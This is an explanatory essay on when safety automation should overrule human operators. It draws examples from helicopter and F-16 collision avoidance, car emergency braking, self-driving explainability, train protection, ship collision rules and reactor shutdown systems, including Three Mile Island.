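NASA tested a faster response with ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, which issues RAs for turns as well as climbs and descents. For *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023) put 12 helicopter pilots in a simulator of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Each pilot flew ten encounters by hand and ten in which software carried out the RAs. Pilots could override the software by moving the control stick.

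The software responded within 1 second and the pilots in about 2 seconds on average, so automation saved very little time. No encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, whether the software or the pilot responded. But the pilots knew that a conflict was coming every few minutes, and Smith and colleagues regard their response times as about the fastest anyone could expect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a pilot would respond to their first resolution advisory in eight years.

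Pilots overrode the automatic RA in 8 of 120 encounters, most often because a descent was taking them too close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data, but the pilots could see the terrain through the simulator's windows. They overrode the automatic return to course more often, in 14 encounters. After a turn, the autopilot sometimes tried to rejoin the route by flying a full circle, which could put the aircraft back on a collision course. NASA had used much simpler logic for the return to course than for the RAs.

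Seven of the 12 pilots preferred the automatic version, too few to show a general preference. The pilots agreed more strongly that the system needed terrain information, rating this need 4.9 out of 5 for the automatic version. With that information, the system could avoid many of the descents that made pilots intervene.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It protects pilots who are distracted, disoriented, or unconscious because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines the aircraft's position, motion, and performance with a digital map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

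Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the system works from the time to impact, because a fixed minimum altitude would not always prevent a crash. The height needed for a recovery shows why. For a pull-up at 5 g and constant speed, with the wings already level,

height lost = (speed² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ 4]

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 650 knots, or about 1,100 ft per second, an aircraft in a 10-degree dive loses about 140 ft. In a 55-degree dive it loses about 3,800 ft. A minimum altitude high enough for the steep dive would interrupt every low-level flight, and one that allowed low flying would come far too late in the steep dive.

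The system also waits until almost the last moment to take control. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that its designers ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision comes last because a system that took control during an attack or a training fight could endanger the pilot, and pilots would switch it off.

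To find out how late Auto GCAS should act, test pilots flew towards the ground in many conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Auto GCAS has to act after the point where a recovery no longer seems a nuisance, but before it is too late to succeed. The designers called this interval the "nuisance budget".

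Before the system activates, two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects information in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the danger grows, until they meet. A conscious pilot can therefore see an activation coming and pull up first.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was considered the fourth confirmed save by Auto GCAS. A student in Arizona had lost consciousness in a hard turn. According to an account quoted by Fighter Sweep, the aircraft was at 10,800 ft in a 55-degree dive when the instructor called "2 recover!" for the second time. Slightly less than 2 seconds later, it was at 8,760 ft and Auto GCAS began the recovery. The student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

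The aircraft was falling at more than 1,000 ft per second. If the system had asked for consent and waited the 5 seconds that TCAS II allows for a response, the recovery would have started below 3,800 ft, about the height the pull-up in the example needs, so the answer would have come too late.

### The record and the pilots' trust

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, figures the head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

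A count of saves leaves out any cases in which the system failed or interfered. The test record adds a little evidence, since Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560 (at 95% confidence). The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before, so they accepted from the start that a few would still occur.

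Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it did not activate when they didn't need it. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. None of these reasons requires a pilot to know how the algorithm predicts a collision.

Test pilots had seen the system work many times, but in an online survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% reported an activation. The others must have based their trust largely on training and on what they had heard. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. It found that the pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, though they remained somewhat sceptical and tended to blame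 faults on the hardware.

Both groups of researchers saw a risk that pilots would use the chevrons, which show exactly how close the system is to acting, to fly lower or more aggressively than before. Auto GCAS's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had, so a display that helps pilots predict when the system will act could also reduce the safety it provides.

### Should a person have the final say?

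The best argument for human authority is that a person may have information the system lacks, as the helicopter pilots did when they saw the ground. Londner and Moss also caution that declining an RA is not necessarily unsafe, because many RAs occur in safe encounters.

Faulty sensors, like those that set off MCAS on the 737 MAX, are a second reason. But a person can help in such cases only if the fault has not also cut off the information they need. In January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V without Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had described a mission computer fault and said he could not see his flight path or determine his altitude. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), said Auto GCAS would not have worked either if that computer had failed, because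 it relies on the same data.

Accountability is a weaker argument for giving a pilot the final say, because making someone responsible for a choice they had no time to consider does not improve the choice. A pilot who has the final say can answer for the decision, as under the FAA's exception for crews who can see the other aircraft. If Auto GCAS recovers too late, the people who set and approved its thresholds are the ones who can answer for it.

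The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on human override in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Their manual skills fade without practice, and they have to take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than a person, the person also has no good way to check its decisions as they happen. Operators may therefore need more training as the automation becomes more reliable.

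The point about attention applies only partly to RAs, since a spoken alert tells the pilot when to start watching. Loss of skill is a more serious problem. Training programmes recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years, and a pilot whose autopilot flies the few real RAs may get no other practice. In general aviation, mostly private and business flying, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Bainbridge predicted this decline in skill, although the committee's warning is not a measurement of it.

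Her argument shows that a disconnect button is a safeguard only if the person can tell when to press it. It does not show that the machine should always overrule the person. More practice is one remedy, and she saw the need for it.

### A test for override

Whether an override helps depends on how often the system is wrong, how well the person can tell, and what each kind of mistake costs. Let

- p be the probability that the system's action is wrong
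- d be the probability that the person stops a wrong action in time
- f be the probability that the person stops a right one
- W be the harm that stopping a wrong action prevents
- R be the harm that stopping a right action causes.

Allowing an override reduces the expected harm if

p × d × W > (1 − p) × f × R

The unconscious student had a d of zero. The time available also limits d, because the person has to notice the problem, decide and act, and the aircraft has to respond, before the harm is unavoidable.

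Independent information makes d larger than f. Someone who sees only what the system sees, and judges it no better, will stop right and wrong actions about equally often. Then d and f cancel out, and an override helps only if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × R. But in that case the system does more harm than good by acting, and the designers should fix or remove it.

Take an airliner whose autopilot is flying an RA from TCAS II, while the other crew follows its own RA. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, out of 1,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS II, fewer than 2 still did so when both pilots followed their RAs, and about 39 did when one pilot ignored them. Suppose that the pilot could have prevented both of the remaining NMACs by overriding. Then p is 0.002, W is 1 NMAC and R is about 0.039:

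0.002 × d > 0.998 × f × 0.039

d ÷ f > 19.5

The pilot would have to be about 20 times as likely to reject a bad RA as a good one. For ACAS Xa the figure is about 10, because the new logic works better when a pilot does not respond. Both figures assume that a pilot who disconnects the autopilot carries on as before. They would be higher if the pilot manoeuvred against the RA, because that would do more harm. Wrongly rejecting the RA would also do far more harm if the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system, since it would not be manoeuvring to avoid a collision.

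The traffic display can't give a pilot that much accuracy, because it relies on the same transponder replies as TCAS II. The view from the window is independent, but pilots have misjudged the other aircraft's path or looked at the wrong aircraft. A terrain warning, however, uses information that TCAS II does not have. If half of the RAs that coincided with such a warning would lead to a crash, p would be 0.5. Even if a crash counted as no worse than an NMAC, d ÷ f would have to exceed only 0.039, so the pilot should disconnect at once.

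For this airliner, then, the autopilot should fly the RA unless the crew gets a stall, windshear or terrain warning, which is close to ICAO's rule for pilots who fly by hand. The crew should also take over if the vertical speed does not move into the green band. EUROCONTROL assumed in its simulations that the equipment works, so p does not cover an autopilot that fails to fly the RA. A pilot can check for that failure without knowing why TCAS II called for a climb.

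## The same tasks in cars, trains, ships and nuclear reactors

How much authority a safety system should have depends partly on whether it has a safe action to fall back on. A train can nearly always stop safely and a reactor can shut down, but a car or a ship can stop safely only in some circumstances, and an airliner in flight cannot stop at all. This affects how each system decides, what its operator may override and what the operator needs to know.

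### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or both to track what is ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Like TCAS II, it divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, but it acts only in the last second or two. For a stationary obstacle, the braking distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Dividing by the speed gives the latest time at which full braking can still prevent the collision:

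latest time to brake = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

On a dry road, a car can slow down at about 8 m/s². To prevent a collision at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the brakes must come on 0.7 seconds before the collision would otherwise happen. At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), they must come on 1.7 seconds before.

A driver might also steer around the obstacle. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at either 25 or 62 mph. At 25 mph, the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, and few drivers would then object to the braking. At 62 mph, it has to brake while the driver still has 0.8 seconds left to start swerving, and some drivers will be about to change lanes anyway. Auto GCAS could be designed to wait until a recovery no longer seemed a nuisance and still act in time, but automatic braking at 62 mph cannot.

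That speed matters because a US rule issued in May 2024 requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and detect pedestrians in the dark. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. An industry association has challenged the rule in court, and the case is on hold.

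On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving its deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Several trade publications reported the extension as settled, but the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

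*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found the proposal especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some models and would have to stop selling them.

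Nearly all new cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the dispute is about how well it must work. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary agreement have now fitted AEB to nearly all their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

### What drivers can override and what they believe

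Drivers can usually cancel automatic emergency braking with the accelerator or the steering wheel. UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies, requires that drivers be able to interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. The American rule prohibits a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles.

An alert driver is better placed to override automatic braking than a pilot is to override an RA, because the driver's view through the windscreen is independent of the radar and the obstacle is usually visible. Truck drivers have reported false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints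 that they braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes coming to a complete stop in their lane. A driver can see at once that the road is clear, but also has to know how to cancel the braking, and has perhaps a second to do it before the vehicle behind becomes the greater danger.

Many drivers know much less than that. McDonald, Carney and McGehee surveyed owners of recent cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2018. About one in six did not know whether their car had automatic braking. Nearly two in five did not know the limits of the collision warning and automatic braking, or confused the two. Some believed, for instance, that the warning system would apply the brakes, a dangerous mistake if the car only warns.

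The systems still prevent many crashes. In 2017, Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without them. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking 50% less often. As risk ratios, the measure used for aircraft, these are 0.73 and 0.50. Rear-end crashes are common enough to measure this effect on real roads, but mid-air collisions are too rare. The difference between the two figures suggests how much less effective a system is when it depends on an untrained person to respond.

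Drivers normally get only a sound and a light from an automatic emergency braking system before it brakes. NHTSA's proposal would add tests of whether the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Such alerts would help drivers interpret the absence of a warning, which pilots also find hard, because without them a car with a blocked sensor behaves the same way as a car with nothing ahead.

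### The Motional experiment

A self-driving car makes many more decisions than an emergency brake, and the planner that chooses its path is often a neural network. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested whether explanations help the person behind the wheel predict what such a car will do. *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

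Their method, CW-Net, adds a layer in the middle of the planner that converts its internal calculations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose the car's path, whereas a surrogate tree only imitates a network. A screen shows the concepts to the driver. The researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

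On a test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. Tomov (2026), an author of the study, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. This explanation was useful because it accurately showed that the planner was responding to a vehicle that did not exist. It did not show why the planner had made the mistake, so the researchers had to infer this from its training data.

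In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist. CW-Net indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and later analysis found that a separate backup system had applied the brakes. The safety driver became more careful around cyclists. Without the screen, each successful stop would have strengthened a false belief that the planner could handle cyclists.

Both cases are better evidence of understanding than a trust rating, because the driver's new belief led to a correct prediction. But they come from one experienced driver and an early planner with known gaps, which gave the explanations more mistakes to reveal. In an online study by the same researchers, 120 people predicted what a car would do in real traffic scenes from Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved their predictions. These participants could concentrate on predicting, without having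 to drive or take over.

CW-Net may not recognise its concepts reliably. According to MIT's account, the large training set lets it recognise them accurately, but the 2024 version of the paper reported weak accuracy. If the layer often mislabels what the planner is responding to, the car still acts on the score shown, but the driver will misread what the score means.

The driver also learned from repeated stops on a closed track, with time to think between them. In an emergency, reading a phrase on a screen would take some of the driver's attention off the road. CW-Net therefore seems most useful to engineers and test drivers, who can apply what they learn on one drive to the next.

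### Braking curves on trains

A train's driver often has to begin braking long before the place to stop is in view. Automatic train protection receives the distance to that place from the track or by radio and calculates how fast the train may go at every point before it. The calculation uses the same formula as for a car:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

For a train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) that can slow down at 0.7 m/s²,

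44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,410 m

Working backwards gives the highest safe speed at any remaining distance. With 600 m to go, it is

√(2 × 0.7 × 600) ≈ 29 m/s, or about 104 km/h

Plotting this speed against distance gives the braking curve. Real systems also allow for gradients, errors in the measured position and the time the brakes take to reach full force. At 160 km/h, a delay of 2 seconds adds 89 m to the stopping distance.

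In the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard that European railways are gradually adopting, the cab display shows the train's speed, the permitted speed and the distance to the target. If the driver exceeds the permitted speed, a warning sounds. If the speed keeps rising, the system applies the brakes.

The driver can always brake earlier or harder than the system requires but cannot release the brakes while the train's speed is above the curve. Depending on the country's settings, the driver can release an emergency brake either once the speed is back within the limit or only after the train has stopped. ETCS has an "override" function for passing the point where the train's permission to move ends, for example when a signal has failed. It works only at a standstill or low speed, and the driver normally needs the signaller's permission.

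This restriction is reasonable because drivers rarely know something that would justify going faster. They cannot see 1,410 m around a bend, and an unnecessary stop usually only delays the train. By the test for override, the great harm of wrongly cancelling the brakes outweighs the small benefit of correctly cancelling them. A fire in a tunnel is an exception, because stopping there can trap the passengers. Many trains therefore let the driver delay a stop when a passenger pulls the emergency handle.

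The logic is simple enough for a driver to predict and an investigator to check by hand, but it can still fail if someone enters the wrong numbers. Suppose the system is set for a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², but the loaded train can achieve only 0.5 m/s². The train then needs about 1,980 m to stop, and a driver who follows the braking curve exactly will overrun by about 560 m. For an ETCS driver, checking the train data before departure can therefore matter more than understanding the curve.

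People can also switch off the protection before the journey begins. On 19 September 1997 an express train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had automatic train protection, but it was switched off, and an older warning system on the train was out of order. The decision to run the train anyway removed the safeguard, so the driver had nothing to override. The same happens on a smaller scale when an airliner flies with TCAS II out of service.

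### Ships and rules written for judgement

Ships avoid each other under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which assign duties according to how two ships meet:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13):** The overtaking ship keeps clear.
- **Head-on (Rule 14):** Both ships turn to starboard, which is to the right.
- **Crossing (Rule 15):** The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way.

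The ship that does not have to give way must keep its course and speed, but may manoeuvre if the other fails to act. Unlike two TCAS II units, two ships need no messages to coordinate, as long as both crews interpret the situation the same way.

The regulations leave room for disagreement. They set a precise boundary for overtaking, more than 22.5 degrees behind the line across the ship's middle, but give no angle for head-on and no numerical definition of collision risk. In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Treloar, Varghese and colleagues note that the 1972 convention rejected a proposal to judge this risk only by how close the ships would pass. The drafters left the rules somewhat vague to cover unforeseen situations and to let courts interpret them, but a programmer has to replace each vague phrase with a threshold.

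The choice of threshold can change a ship's duties. *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, by El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues, describes software that advises a ship's officers and gives its reasons. The software needed a limit on how far to either side of the bow counts as "ahead". Navigators usually use 10 degrees, but the designers of a standard set of 55 test encounters used 5. The software missed head-on encounters when the angle was narrower and crossings when it was wider.

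The software did best with an angle of roughly 7 to 9 degrees. With some tolerance for borderline cases, it classified all 101 pairs of ships in the test set correctly. But El-Mihoub and colleagues chose the angle and the tolerance on the same encounters, so the result doesn't show how the software would perform on new traffic. Without the tolerance, the software classified one encounter as a crossing from one ship's position but not from the other's. At sea, that could leave two crews with different ideas of who must give way.

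### Reasons a navigator can check

For each recommendation, the software offers a choice of a summary that cites the rule, a fuller explanation or the list of facts behind it. An officer can also change the situation on screen and see whether the advice changes. Such explanations are more practical at sea than in a cockpit because there is more time to read them. Two ships 6 nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, have 12 minutes until they meet.

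Rule-based reasons can still be wrong. In one of the published templates, a ship crossing from another's starboard side must give way, but under Rule 15 the other ship must. In a sample explanation, a ship must give way to one on its port side, although it would normally have the right to keep its course in that position. The facts listed beside the sample support giving way, so the advice seems correct and the sentence explaining it wrong. The programmers wrote the sentences separately from the logic that selects the advice, so the two may not match. El-Mihoub and colleagues assessed the explanations only qualitatively, and a test with navigators might have caught these errors.

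Treloar and colleagues had a program learn readable rules from examples. They divided the directions around a ship into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees each and gave the program five encounters, two of which were overtaking. The program produced an overtaking rule that matched Rule 13 except on the starboard side, where it left out two sectors because none of the examples covered them.

That small gap reverses which ship must give way. Under the regulation, a ship approaching from those sectors is overtaking and must keep clear, but the learned rule would treat it as crossing, so the ship ahead would have to give way. An engineer can find the mistake by comparing two numbers with the regulation, which would be much harder with a neural network.

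Such a check works only where the correct answer is already written down. Treloar and colleagues also want to teach the program exceptions that come from court decisions, such as one about a ship whose depth in the water limited where it could go. An expert has to judge whether the program has learned those exceptions correctly. El-Mihoub and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure how well a system complies with the COLREGs, so researchers score only simple outcomes, such as whether a collision occurred.

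### The code for autonomous ships

Regulators now have to approve such systems without that measure. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The voluntary code has applied since 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

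The master of an autonomous ship remains responsible for it at all times, even when working from a control centre ashore. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that the crew in charge should be able to interpret the ship's outputs, verify its decisions and override them. That is much more than ICAO asks of pilots who receive an RA. Ships have longer warning times, so the requirement is realistic for one ship on open water, but less so for a person supervising several.

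The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), addresses this partly through the approval process. If a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. Each ship also needs defined conditions in which it can operate safely. If it leaves those conditions, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and that people can test.

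Designers of an autonomous ship may need several fallback states, because stopping does not always make a ship safe. A ship that stops in a narrow channel can drift aground or block other traffic, though it may be in little danger in open water. An autonomous ship also has no privileges over conventional ships, so its behaviour has to make sense to crews who follow the ordinary rules and may not know that a computer is steering.

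### How a reactor votes to shut down

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and temperature with fixed limits. If one goes past its limit, the system drops or drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Since a single faulty sensor could prevent a shutdown or cause a needless one, designers use several separate channels and combine their outputs by voting. Many reactors shut down when any two of four channels show a measurement past its limit.

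Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm, and that the channels fail independently:

| Channels needed for a shutdown | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Both of two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
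| Any two of four | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

Compared with a single channel, two channels can make either false or missed activations less likely, but only by making the other more likely. A system that acts when any two of its four channels agree reduces both errors. Boeing's corrected MCAS needs both sensors to agree, which makes a false activation much less likely but a missed one more likely. This trade-off suits MCAS because its false activations killed people.

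The figures depend on the channels failing independently. If all four use the same faulty software or the same wrong limit, they will fail together and the vote will not help. Some plants therefore have a second shutdown system that works differently.

Operators can shut the reactor down manually at any time. Once an automatic shutdown has begun, the design ensures that it finishes, and operators must then take a further, deliberate step to restart the reactor. As on a train, they can act more cautiously than the system requires but cannot easily override it.

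### Three Mile Island

A reactor's core still produces heat after shutdown and can be dangerous if it isn't cooled. Operators have more authority over cooling than over shutdown, and at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that authority led to the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically within about 8 seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. The operators concluded that the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped.

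About two minutes after the start, falling pressure automatically switched on the emergency cooling pumps, which injected roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the pressuriser, a tank whose water level normally shows how full the cooling system is. The level was rising because coolant was escaping through the valve at the top of the tank, while steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. The operators had learned never to let this tank fill completely, and within minutes they turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

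More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then part of the core was no longer under water, and about half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The pumps followed a simple rule and started when the pressure fell below a limit. Knowing that rule better would hardly have helped the operators, because their mistake was about the plant. They believed it had too much water when it was losing water, so reducing the flow made sense to them. More than 100 alarms in the first few minutes made the mistake harder to find. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen may have made a similar mistake about the other aircraft.

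Too much water can also damage the system, and operators eventually have to reduce the flow, so a rule against touching the pumps would not be enough. It is better to tell operators when they may reduce it. After the accident, American plants installed instruments that show the position of the relief valve itself and how close the coolant is to boiling. New emergency procedures told operators to act on such measurements, so that, as with an RA, they could respond correctly before they understood the cause.

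### What carries over from aviation

Aviation's approach to collision avoidance relies on four conditions that the other fields meet only in part:

| Field | Training with the system | Coordination with others | Common standard | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Regular, for all crews | Automatic between equipped aircraft | Published logic | Routine recording of RAs |
| Cars | Usually none | None | Performance tests only | Complaints and crash data |
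| Trains | Required for drivers | Through the signalling | ETCS in much of Europe | Onboard recorders |
| Ships | General training in the COLREGs | Shared rules and radio | COLREGs, plus a voluntary code | Mostly accident investigations |
| Reactors | Extensive, on simulators | Within one plant | Common principles, different designs | Required for significant events |

Training matters most for systems that only give advice. The instruction "Climb, climb" works because pilots have practised the response, and even so many respond too weakly. A driver who gets their first emergency warning in ten years has not practised responding to it, so the car has to brake by itself. Other findings from aviation apply to cars with little change. A warning should have one obvious meaning, and the driver should know in advance which situations the system cannot detect.

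Automatic emergency systems in cars can work without coordination as long as they only brake, because two braking cars do not steer into each other. If the systems also swerved, designers would face the problem that made turns hard to coordinate in ACAS Xu, and they would face it with vehicles from dozens of manufacturers and many older cars that have no such system.

Cars have no common decision logic. The American braking rule sets the results a car must achieve on a test track and leaves the method to the manufacturer, so a driver who changes cars cannot assume that the new one will brake at the same moment or recognise the same obstacles. An investigator who wants to know why a car braked needs the manufacturer's help, whereas RTCA and EUROCAE publish the logic of TCAS II and ACAS X. But performance tests let manufacturers improve their systems without waiting for a committee, which is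 an advantage while the technology is changing quickly.

Reporting seems the easiest practice to copy, since newer cars, trains and ships can record when a safety system acted and what the operator did. But reports help only if they change what operators are told. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators saw the pressuriser level rise and reduced the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. In early 1978, an engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same response at higher power could uncover the core. The engineer asked for new instructions to operators, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received them.
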